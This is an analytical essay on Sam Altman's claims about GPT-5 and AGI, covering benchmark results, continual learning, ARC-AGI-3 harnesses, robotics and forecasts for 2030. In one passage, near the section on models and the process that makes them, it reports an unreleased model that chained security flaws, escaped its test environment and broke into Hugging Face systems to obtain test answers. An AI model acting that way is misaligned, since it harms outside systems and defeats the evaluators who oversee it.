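The best-known easy task that language models get wrong is counting the letters in a word. Models process text as numbered tokens, not as letters. "Strawberry" may reach the model as two or three numbers, which don't show how many times the letter r occurs. The model can only answer if it learned the spelling of each token during training. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's trouble with parts of words to tokens, and gave it no marks for questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". GPT-5 got full marks on these questions, so by August 2025 this was mostly a weakness of older models.

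GPT-5's failures in GDPval were odder. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. Anyone who opened the files would have noticed, but GPT-5 makes documents by writing code and can finish one without processing an image of the page. It checked its work by looking at such images only 15% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues then instructed it to avoid unusual characters, including one kind of hyphen that many computers display badly, and to convert each page to an image and check it. The inspection rate rose to 97% and the black squares disappeared. GPT-5 could have avoided the squares all along, but did not do so unprompted. The instructions helped less with PowerPoint files, 64% of which still had glaring errors.

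GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because its parameters were fixed, so it kept nothing from a conversation that had left its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues' sample tasks include recalling a grocery list or an address from earlier in the day, which most people can do. Altman told Abram that his ChatGPT had got to know him over the years, but he also said that everyone would use the same underlying model with different context added. ChatGPT saves text about the user and supplies it to the model again later. OpenAI's newest models still lack continual learning.

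GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, meaning confident false statements. One sample question in the paper asks about Napoleon's strategy for winning his South African campaign. Napoleon never fought there, and a person who knew that would say so. Pre-training probably explains part of the problem, because it rewards likely continuations, and in most text a question about a general's strategy is followed by a description of the strategy.

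### "Smarter" and "smarter in many ways"

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists can summarise a person's results in a single figure for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that the debate about general intelligence in machines has largely ignored this research. GPT-5's results don't follow the same pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 29 of 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 8 of 30 for working memory and the two kinds of long-term memory. Whether GPT-5 seems at least the equal of an educated adult or badly impaired therefore depends on how much weight one gives each group of abilities, which no experiment can settle.

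That makes Altman's wording in the Berlin interview defensible. GPT-5 could answer more questions than he could on most subjects, solve technical problems that he couldn't, and beat experienced professionals at their own work in more than a third of comparisons. Headlines shortened his remark to the claim that GPT-5 was smarter than he is, which can't be measured unless someone decides how much each ability counts. Hendrycks and colleagues described the AI systems of 2025 as "narrower than well-educated humans overall but far smarter on some specific tasks".

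## What does Altman say is missing, and is it still missing?

The phrase "all-around reasoning" came from NewsBytes, but Altman has named gaps himself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, he told reporters that it fell short of his own idea of AGI because it did not keep learning from what it encountered in use. He gave a longer list in an episode of the podcast *Invest Like the Best* dated 28 July 2026, when he was talking about GPT-5.6. In August 2026 he added that the AI he used had too little information about him and his work.

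On the podcast, Altman had compared AI to a genie that grants wishes, and the host, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, asked what still stood between OpenAI and the genie. Altman's answer appears in a condensed Chinese translation, Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi、蒸馏和机器人* (2026). (Going by the chapter list in the Invest Like the Best show notes, the exchange comes about 20 minutes into the English recording.) Altman said OpenAI was already very close. Since the release of GPT-5.6, even real sceptics had told him they struggled to name anything they wanted from the model that it couldn't do. He said people still couldn't cure cancer by telling the model to do it, or have robots carry out a complicated physical task, and the model couldn't keep learning while it was running.

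Better reasoning would help with all of these gaps but would not close them by itself. A cure also needs experiments, a physical task needs a machine with hands, and continual learning needs a model that retains what it works out. Altman considered some gaps more serious than others. He said that continual learning was perhaps not a hard requirement for AGI, though he certainly wanted it. A year earlier, he had withheld the AGI label because models could not learn continually.

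### Learning while running

The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, a newsletter summary of an interview from after the release of GPT-5.2, suggests that he means the ability to realise that you are missing something, learn it overnight and come back better. Models cannot do this, though most employees can. A junior accountant who gets a client's tax treatment wrong on Monday can read up on it that evening, and will get it right on Tuesday and probably for years afterwards. A model can also look up the rule, often in seconds, but the correction exists only as text in its context window, and its parameters do not change.

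The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on each day's work. The trouble is that a model doesn't have a separate set of parameters for each skill. Many of the same numbers take part in translating Polish, writing Python and adding up a column of figures, so a change that helps with one can damage another. Let *N* be the penalty on the new material and *O* the penalty on everything the model could do before. A training step moves the parameters by −η∇*N*, where η is a small step size and ∇*N* lists how steeply *N* rises with each parameter. For a small step, the old penalty changes by about

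−η (∇*O* · ∇*N*)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the old skills improve along with the new one. If it is negative, the old penalty rises, and the training program doesn't correct this because it computes only the penalty on the new material. After thousands of such steps, a model can be good at the new task but much worse at the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

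A developer can partly remedy this by mixing old material in with the new, or by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on. Both methods suit a company that tests and releases a new version every couple of months, but they are harder to apply to a model that learns from every customer. Each customer would need a separate add-on, since one firm's trade secrets shouldn't turn up in another firm's answers. The model would also change after release, so the earlier safety tests would be out of date, and some users would try to teach it something harmful.

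People do change a model's parameters during use on a small scale. In test-time training, a program briefly retrains a model on a puzzle's worked examples before the model attempts the puzzle. This technique reached 53.5% on the private puzzles of the first ARC-AGI benchmark in ARC Prize's 2024 competition. It is learning in the strict sense, but only for one puzzle, and the program usually discards the changes afterward.

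The common substitute is external memory, such as the notes a model can keep in Codex or the text ChatGPT saves about its users. It doesn't change the parameters, so it avoids catastrophic forgetting, and users can read, correct or delete the notes. But a note helps only if the software finds it at the right moment, and every note takes up space in the context window. Some skills are also hard to write down. A radiologist who has looked at ten thousand scans could fill a notebook with advice, but a beginner who read it would still not be as good.

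Researchers can measure how much a model can do with notes, and by the end of 2026 it was much more than it had seemed in July.

### ARC-AGI-3, games without rules

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), an agent receives at each step a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. Nobody tells it what the coloured shapes are, what the actions do or how to win, and it gets no points along the way. It has to guess the rules by trying actions and seeing what changes. Every game has several levels of increasing difficulty. In an example from *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the first level takes five moves and the sixth takes fifty.

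Because the rules are new to the agent, most of what it knows about a game by the sixth level comes from playing it. The benchmark therefore tests learning on the spot, which is close to what Altman says is missing. It is also close to the 2019 definition of AGI by François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks. *ARC Prize 2025* describes that definition as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems it was neither designed nor trained for. The definition in OpenAI's charter places much less emphasis than Chollet's on learning and much more on work.

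The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number needed by people who were also seeing the game for the first time. To get 100%, an agent has to complete every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Because an agent also loses points for wasted moves, a score of 30% doesn't mean that it won 30% of the games.

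The human comparison is fairly careful. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and the AI got the same instructions and list of available actions, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. Each game was beaten by at least two people, and most by many more. But ARC Prize removed or revised games that proved too hard for people, and an average player would score below the 100% given for humans, as with ARC-AGI-2.

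The best verified score by a model at launch was 0.51%, according to Zeng and colleagues. By July the best score was 7.78%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model that Altman described on the podcast as close to a genie. Sol scored 13.33% on ARC Prize's published practice games.

OpenAI responded the day after the podcast with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers had been puzzled by Sol's low scores, because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. One of the two settings kept the model's earlier reasoning available from one move to the next. The other, compaction, shortened a long conversation so that play could continue when the context window filled up. With both enabled, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the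 official leaderboard had got past the first. Even tripled, the higher of Sol's two scores is only about 40%, so forgetting can't have been the only problem.

### The perfect scores of August

Other developers went further by changing the software around the model, which they call a harness. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and plan its next moves inside the program. This way, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated, because they used a higher reasoning setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score.

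In August the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that its agent system, AVO, had scored 100% on the 25 public games, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA had built AVO to speed up the low-level code that runs on its chips, and connected it to the games with few changes. AVO used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose parameters NVIDIA left unchanged. To this model it adds a persistent memory of earlier attempts, their results and the reasoning so far, and a supervisor that detects when the agent is repeating itself and steers it towards another approach.

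ARC Prize's own figure for Claude Opus 5 was about 30%, but NVIDIA warns against crediting the other 70 points to memory and supervision. The two runs used different reasoning settings and evaluation set-ups, and the experiment did not isolate what the memory contributed. NVIDIA's own comparison gives another reason for doubt. A rival system, VISTA, had already completed the same 183 levels with the same model running in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary tool for programmers. VISTA needed about 14% more actions but did not use NVIDIA's supervisor. NVIDIA's particular way of keeping track of the game was evidently not essential, though some way of doing so probably was.

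Chollet objected within hours. According to 新智元, he argued that scoring 100% on the public demonstration games is not scoring 100% on the benchmark, just as clearing a video game's tutorial is not finishing the game. ARC Prize publishes those games so that developers can practise on them, and ranks models on games it keeps hidden. Developers can watch an agent fail on a public game and adjust the harness until it succeeds, perhaps without meaning to tailor the harness to that game. AVO's was the third perfect score on the public set in about six weeks, which suggests that the set had become easy to beat and that scores on it were weak evidence of how an agent would do on the hidden games.

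A few days later, on 3 September, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with results on the semi-private set, whose games are hidden from the public. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, much as OpenAI had done in July. The table adds the scores that ARC Prize released on 4 December, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

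| Model | Reported | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. Constantin counted the gap between Astra's two scores against OpenAI, but the adapter contains no information about the games and only stops the software from discarding what the model has already worked out. With the same two kinds of help, GPT-5.6 Sol only tripled a very low score, so most of the improvement since July must have come from the model.

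Which column to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare companies on equal terms, and Anthropic's model is ahead of OpenAI's there. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the standard set-up erases a model's thoughts after every move and hands it back a notebook, while the human players kept their thoughts. With the adapter, the models have caught up with people. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state of play.

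Forgetting also raised the cost. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's run cost about $26,000 with notes only and $17,000 with the adapter. At the medium setting, the notes-only run cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6%, because Astra used less reasoning on each move and needed many more moves.

### From one game to the next

GPT-6 Astra can learn something new while it runs, but only in the sense of working out a small game world and remembering it until the game ends. NVIDIA's agent needed about 265 actions per game on average, whereas an office job involves that many in a day or two and goes on for years.

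Some evidence suggests that notes can carry knowledge beyond one session. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.6 play the public games and write manuals for them. Using these manuals, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model from Google, scored 96.42, slightly above the human baseline of 95.4 that Bedi gives. Neither model received any training in the process. But Bedi tested Flash on the same games the manuals covered, so it is unclear how much Flash had learned and how much it was just looking up.

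*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows that the method works well even on modest equipment. The agents ran an openly available model on a single graphics card with no internet connection. They tried short sequences of actions and kept confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that survived when the context window filled up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, nearly ten times what the world's best model had scored on the semi-private games in July, though the ratio is rough because the game sets differ. None of the parameters were trained on the test games.

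The gap Altman described in 2025 has narrowed but not closed. Models can now pick up unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as people can, and keep them as long as software stores the text. They still can't turn a month of experience into lasting skill the way the accountant does. This limit matters more in work where skill comes from practice. It may not matter for much office work, because most of what a new employee has to learn can be written down, such as who approves an invoice and which client hates phone calls.

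### One model, or the process that makes models?

On the podcast, Altman also gave an argument against his own position. He suggested that one could say AGI is about the whole machine that makes the models rather than any single model. He said OpenAI was learning new things and discovering new science from one model to the next, and that this was going very well, so he could understand people who said the genie had already arrived.

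The argument has some merit. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has released a new version every seven or eight weeks on average, and each could do things the last one couldn't. To someone who used ChatGPT throughout 2026 and never looked at the version number, it would have seemed like a single assistant that kept getting better, and in that sense it learned.

Learning through new releases was slow, and new models did not learn what any particular user had taught earlier ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff was six months before its release. A firm that corrected GPT-5.6's misunderstanding of its invoices in July had no reason to expect GPT-6 Astra to reflect the correction in September, unless someone had saved it as text. Improvement from one release to the next therefore doesn't answer the complaint that each model stops learning once it is released.

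The larger problem is that the process includes several thousand people. Staff choose the training data, design the tests and decide what to release, so the process does not meet the requirement in OpenAI's charter that AGI be highly autonomous. On the same podcast, Altman described an evaluation in which an unreleased model chained together several previously unknown security flaws, escaped from its test environment, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. It was people at OpenAI who decided to pause training while they worked out how to secure such tests.

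Axios reported that other models had a significant part in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training, and 新智元 describes Astra as an automated research intern that can take an idea for an experiment, write the code in OpenAI's own codebase, run it and report back. If models came to do nearly all of this work, the process as a whole might qualify as AGI even if every model in it had fixed parameters. Until then, the same argument would imply that OpenAI was an AGI in 2019, when it already had a process for producing better and better models but nobody thought the company was one.

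### Context about the user

The most ordinary gap Altman names is the AI's lack of useful context about him, which he described in an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August 2026. Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026) is again a Chinese translation. Altman said the latest models were already quite clever, though he did not want to call them clever enough, and that he now felt more limited by the missing context. He couldn't read every thread on OpenAI's internal chat system, or every customer's story about where ChatGPT had helped and where it had failed. He wanted an agent that could read all of it and use it when he had a decision to make.

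This limitation is different from the lack of continual learning, though the two are easy to confuse. Continual learning wouldn't give a model information about a meeting whose minutes it never received, and a model with fixed parameters could give excellent advice about that meeting if somebody put the minutes in its context window.

The size of the model's context window is part of the difficulty. Altman talked about an AI that uses tens of thousands of pages within seconds. At around 600 tokens a page, GPT-6.2 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens holds about 1,750 pages. Twenty thousand pages would fill it more than eleven times over, so some program has to choose what goes in before the model has read the material. Alternatively, the model can do the searching itself. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place among the papers in the 2026 ARC Prize with a system that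 keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done, and lets it search the record with code. The technique is not limited to games.

The rest of the problem has less to do with models. Colleagues learn much of what they know about a project in informal conversations, and companies have good reasons to be careful about giving one program access to everybody's messages. Altman himself would give an AI far more access than many people would want to. 龙 reports that in the July podcast, Altman imagined a personal AI that listens to meetings, reads documents, watches the screen and keeps thinking while its owner sleeps, and said he would pay a lot for it.

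Altman described the missing context mostly as a failure of product design. He compared the AI of 2026 to the smartphones of about 2003, when most of the technology existed but nobody had yet combined it into an iPhone. He admitted that he still worked much as he had for 20 years, clicking around in his email, copying text between chat programs and keeping to-do lists, although Codex could have done a lot of it for him. Since even the head of OpenAI doesn't give this work to Codex, a lack of intelligence is probably not the main obstacle.

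The evidence on office work partly fits Altman's account. GPT-5 did worse in the GDPval study when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened its instructions, which suggests that lack of context was a bottleneck in 2025. But more context would not necessarily solve the problem. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast recorded in July, lists complex real-world tasks among the things models still struggle with, and counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. A task is messy when its goal shifts halfway through, or when two people in charge want different things. If they disagree, an agent can have every relevant document and still be unable to determine whose instructions to follow.

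### Curing cancer on request

Altman's cancer example is the hardest of his tests and the least suitable as a test of AGI, because no person, hospital or drug company can cure cancer on request. The charter compares AI with humans at paid work, but a system could do the whole job of both an oncologist and a biochemist and still be unable to cure cancer. A system that cured it would be closer to superintelligence as Altman described it in Berlin.

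Cancer is also many diseases, and a treatment has to go through several stages. A model can read the literature, propose a target and design a molecule, but somebody then has to make the molecule and test it on cells, animals and finally patients. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however well the drug was designed. Better predictions would mean fewer failed trials, but it is hard to see how they could eliminate trials altogether.

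AI's recent successes in mathematics are only limited evidence about whether it could find a cure. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team concluded from proofs such as that of the Riemann hypothesis that the best AI systems can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. But nobody can state "this drug is safe and works" in a form that a computer can check like a proof. ARC Prize plans to launch its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. It focuses on what ARC Prize calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. The results may show whether the models lack an ability needed to find a cure or are mostly limited by the need for laboratory work.

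### Robots

Altman has been consistent about physical work, and blunt about why it matters to him. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week* quotes him describing what he calls a nightmare scenario, in which computers can do incredible things but people have to "run around the physical world as the actuators of the AGI". An actuator is the part of a machine that moves things. In his example, the AI asks somebody to move a table.

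Robots are behind for reasons that have little to do with how well a model reasons. Language models learned from enormous amounts of text that people had already written. There is no comparable collection of recordings of what a hand feels and does when it folds a shirt, so developers have to collect the data with real robots or generate it in simulation, where cloth and friction never behave quite as they do in reality. A robot also has to react in a fraction of a second, while a reasoning model may take minutes. And some of a robot's mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone the way a programming agent can undo a change to code.

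Small error rates add up quickly in this kind of work. Suppose a robot has to clear a table in 20 steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and it can't recover from any of them, it finishes the job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. A film of a robot clearing a table is therefore weak evidence of reliability, because the viewer doesn't know how many attempts came before it.

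Altman seems to have had this in mind when he predicted on the podcast that robots would have their ChatGPT moment within two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. According to 龙, he meant that ordinary people would type in their own instructions and watch the robot carry them out, not that there would be another video of a robot dog. That is a much better test than a demonstration, because the company doesn't choose the task. But neither Huxiu nor 龙 reports a success rate for the robots of 2026, so it is hard to check his date against a trend.

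By Altman's own account, this gap was still far from closed in July 2026, and it is the one that progress in language models does least to close. The charter doesn't mention physical labour, so how much the gap matters for AGI depends on how one reads that omission. A mild version of his nightmare already exists. In one of the experiments Wiblin describes, an AI manages a real café, dealing with the suppliers, the government paperwork and the staff.

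## How can GPT-5 be smarter than Altman, not be AGI, and point to 2030?

Altman's statements can be reconciled because they concern different sets of tasks and compare the models with different people. This would be harder if intelligence were a single quantity, like height. A model already smarter than the head of a large company should then be at least close to AGI, and a forecast that AI will overtake people by 2030 would come too late.

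In Berlin, Altman called GPT-5 smarter than himself "in many ways", which compares it with one person on an unspecified number of tasks. He did not consider it AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable" models that could "do things that we ourselves cannot do". This forecast compares future models with all of humanity, but perhaps on only a few tasks.

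### An example with ten tasks

For each task *i*, let *mᵢ* be the model's level and *hᵢ* a person's. The model is smarter than that person in many ways if *mᵢ* > *hᵢ* for many tasks, and smarter in all respects if *mᵢ* > *hᵢ* for every task. For the charter's definition of AGI, *hᵢ* is instead the level of people who do that work for a living, and each task has a weight *wᵢ* equal to its share of the value of all paid work. If "most" refers to value, the weights of the tasks on which *mᵢ* > *hᵢ* and the model can work on its own must add up to more than one half.

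All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Share of paid work | Model | An executive | People paid to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions in any field | 4% | 95 | 55 | 80 |
| Mathematics problems | 3% | 95 | 45 | 85 |
| Short programs | 8% | 90 | 40 | 80 |
| Translation | 3% | 90 | 30 | 85 |
| Summaries of long documents | 5% | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Reports | 12% | 80 | 70 | 85 |
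| Dealing with clients | 18% | 40 | 75 | 85 |
| Running a project for months | 20% | 20 | 70 | 85 |
| Learning a job by doing it | 15% | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Repairs and other manual work | 12% | 0 | 40 | 85 |

The model beats the executive on six of the ten tasks, so the executive can truthfully call it smarter in many ways. But those six tasks make up only 35% of paid work. The model beats people who do the work for a living on only five of them, because it loses on reports, and those five make up 23% of paid work. The figure drops to 15% if somebody has to check the model's programs before anyone can use them. The model is far from AGI in the charter's sense, and it is not smarter than the executive in all respects because it loses on the other four tasks.

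Whether the model is smarter "overall" depends on how the tasks are weighted. Its plain average is 61 and the executive's is 56, but when tasks are weighted by their share of paid work, the model averages 43 and the executive 63. Unlike the task-by-task comparisons, both averages also assume that ten points in translation are worth as much as ten points in repairs.

Three weeks after the Berlin interview, Altman said that an AI would "someday" clearly do a much better job of running OpenAI than he did (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded on 17 October 2025). So he thought GPT-5 was smarter than him in many ways but could not yet do his job.

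A model's ability can also vary within a task, so one number per task is still a simplification. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, where a model can answer one question correctly and a similar one confidently but wrongly. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A model with a good average can be hard to use if nobody can tell where the holes are. Somebody has to keep checking its work, which counts against it under the charter.

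The ten-ability definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues leads to the same verdict on GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that an uneven model fails this definition however high its best scores are. A total score can hide that unevenness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets an exceptional score in one ability make up for the complete absence of another, and GPT-5 got its 57% despite a zero for storing memories. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero, but it would also give GPT-4 zero and hide all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the ten individual scores along with the total.

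### What would have to exist by 2030?

People have read Altman's forecast in at least three ways, and these differ greatly in how much they demand.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it requires | Did Altman say it in Berlin? |
|---|---|---|
| Models do some things that no human can | A level above the best human on at least one task | Yes, and he added "extraordinarily capable" |
| Models beat humans at most tasks | A level above working professionals on most paid work | No |
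| Models beat humans at everything | A level above humans on every task | No, though Burgard's question described such a system |

Suppose the best mathematician in the world would score 98 in the invented example, and the next model improves from 95 to 99. It can now do something no human can, but it still beats professionals on only 23% of paid work. It could get past half by also overtaking them on reports and on running projects, which would bring it to 55%. If it could do all that work on its own, it would be AGI in the charter's sense, even if it could not do physical work such as repairing a tap.

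Chess programs already meet the first reading if one ignores the words "extraordinarily capable". *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post from August 2026, points out that the best of them will never lose to a human, however many games they play. Given Altman's example of scientific discoveries, a reasonable test of "extraordinarily capable" would be whether a general-purpose model, rather than a program built for one game or problem, makes discoveries that specialists have long tried and failed to make.

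The year 2030 is also an outer limit, not Altman's best guess. "Very surprised" is vague, but suppose it meant that he saw a 10% chance that no such model would exist at the start of 2030. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same each month until it happened, the chance that it had already happened would reach 50% after about 1.3 years, at the beginning of 2027. If progress raised the monthly chance over time, the halfway point would come later. That fits his expectation that discoveries beyond human reach would become plausible around September 2027. Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline, which gives 2030 as the date when Altman expects AI to surpass humans, therefore presents an outer limit as an estimate and also makes the forecast broader.

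### From rapid progress to 2030

Altman argued briefly in Berlin that progress had been rapid since ChatGPT's launch and that he saw no sign of it slowing down. He had given more reasons in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the least likely part of the work was over, because the hard-won insights behind models like GPT-4 would "take us very far". He also expected progress to reinforce itself, as AI would speed up AI research and the money it earned would pay for more data centres. He described the whole development as "one smooth curve".

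METR's time horizons allow a rough check of Altman's dates. METR (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, about 8.2 doublings before January 2030 would give a horizon of some 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. On the same trend, the horizon would reach a thousand hours, Altman's estimate for a significant new theorem, in the spring of 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, which would move that date up to the spring of 2028.

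Altman's outer limit is thus close to the slower trend, and his "couple of years" is slightly earlier than the faster one suggests. But AI was proving major theorems by 2026, earlier than either trend would suggest, so METR's software tasks were a poor guide to progress even in a related field like mathematics.

Growth may also slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this will happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. A company can increase its spending on something tenfold in a year only while that spending is a small part of its budget. METR had seen no evidence of a slowdown in its data up to May 2026. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential early on, and METR notes that small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different ceilings, so steady growth so far is weak evidence of where it might stop.

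How steep progress looks also depends on the scale. The forum post on y-axes compares METR's chart, which curves upwards, with an index from the research institute Epoch AI, which rises in roughly a straight line. According to the post, the two are essentially the same chart with the vertical axis transformed, and neither measures capability itself. A test can often show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. This is a problem for any date derived from a curve, because progress that looks straight on one scale can bend on another. It is less of a problem for the claim that models will eventually pass people at something, which depends only on who does better.

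### Do the weak spots catch up?

The main objection is that models may keep improving only where they are already strong. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, where 100 means AGI, GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, which came out about two years and five months earlier. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the two totals would expect 100 in early 2029. But three of the ten abilities tested did not improve: storing memories (0 out of 10), retrieving them (4) and speed (3). If each ability had continued at its own pace, the other seven would have reached full marks by about 2032, and the total would have stopped at 77.

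Two models are far too few for a real forecast, but their scores also support a reply to the objection. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 17 came from reasoning, vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-4's weak areas often did not predict GPT-5's.

Models can also work around a weakness without fixing it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", and their main example is a huge context window that makes up for missing long-term memory. They warn that this takes a lot of compute and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Whether a workaround counts depends on the definition of AGI. Theirs measures the underlying abilities, so keeping notes in a file doesn't help much. Under the charter's definition, a system only has to outperform people at the work, so one with poor memory could still qualify by relying on notes.

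METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers evidence from nine benchmarks and Tesla's self-driving software. In mathematics, science questions and programming, time horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that required using a computer through its screen or a web page, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Some of these failures had an almost trivial cause, since the designers of one test traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The self-driving horizon grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

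If AI's weaker skills improve as fast as its stronger ones, they will reach the same level later, but if they improve more slowly, the gap will widen. From mid-2025 to the end of 2029, a time horizon that doubles every 20 months would multiply by about six and a half, while one that doubles every seven months would multiply by about 200. METR found no domain in which progress had clearly stalled, but it had few domains with short horizons and could not tell whether these would catch up or stagnate. It also had almost no data on the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. When AI can do most work probably depends on the skills that improve last, and there is the least evidence about those.

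The answer depends largely on why models improve at many things together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

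Scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the figure was nearly as high between categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). But later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, which produces such correlations even if the abilities are unrelated. Epoch AI also found a smaller second pattern that separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were good at agent tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. Since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, this is some evidence that models improve most at what their developers work on.

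In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked at how the pattern changed over time. Among models from March 2023 to March 2024, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. Among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, it accounted for 64%, and a second factor seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall. The drop suggests that abilities were becoming less correlated, but the evidence is weak because the later group contained only four models.

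To tell which of the two worlds we are in, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained on, then checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Another useful test would be to track several of the domains where models do worst through a series of releases. Improvement before anyone collected special training data would point to the deep world, while scores that stayed flat until a developer paid for such data would point to the contingent one. In the contingent world, progress could still be broad, but only while companies could afford to work on every skill, so Altman's expectation that AI would keep paying for its own expansion would matter much more.

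This objection does little to weaken the forecast Altman made in Berlin, because a model can make a discovery beyond human reach without improving in any of its weak areas. He also expected some weaknesses to last, saying in the October conversation that he would be surprised if GPT-6 had the intangible knowledge of foreign countries for which OpenAI consulted experts. The objection is much stronger against the forecasts in the headlines, which would come true only if models caught up in nearly every area.

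### Did Altman shift between meanings of "smart"?

One could accuse Altman of using "smarter" in two senses, first to say that GPT-5 was smarter than him at answering questions and then to predict a machine smarter than people at everything. A listener could easily get that impression, because Burgard had asked about exactly such a machine and Altman replied without rejecting the description. But his reply technically answered a different, narrower question, much as someone asked when a house will be finished might say that the roof will be on by May.

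The full quotation resolves most of the apparent contradiction. Altman qualified "smarter" with "in many ways" and immediately went on to the many things GPT-5 could not do. His forecast was about what models would be able to do, and did not use the word "smarter". He had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI had built systems "smarter than people in many ways". However, he does not list the ways in the quotation. Since even a pocket calculator is better than its owner at some things, the claim is hard to refute without such a list.

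The accusation is stronger against his use of "superintelligence". Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Altman's criterion, scientific discovery, is much narrower, so anyone who knew the usual definition would have thought he was forecasting much more than he was.

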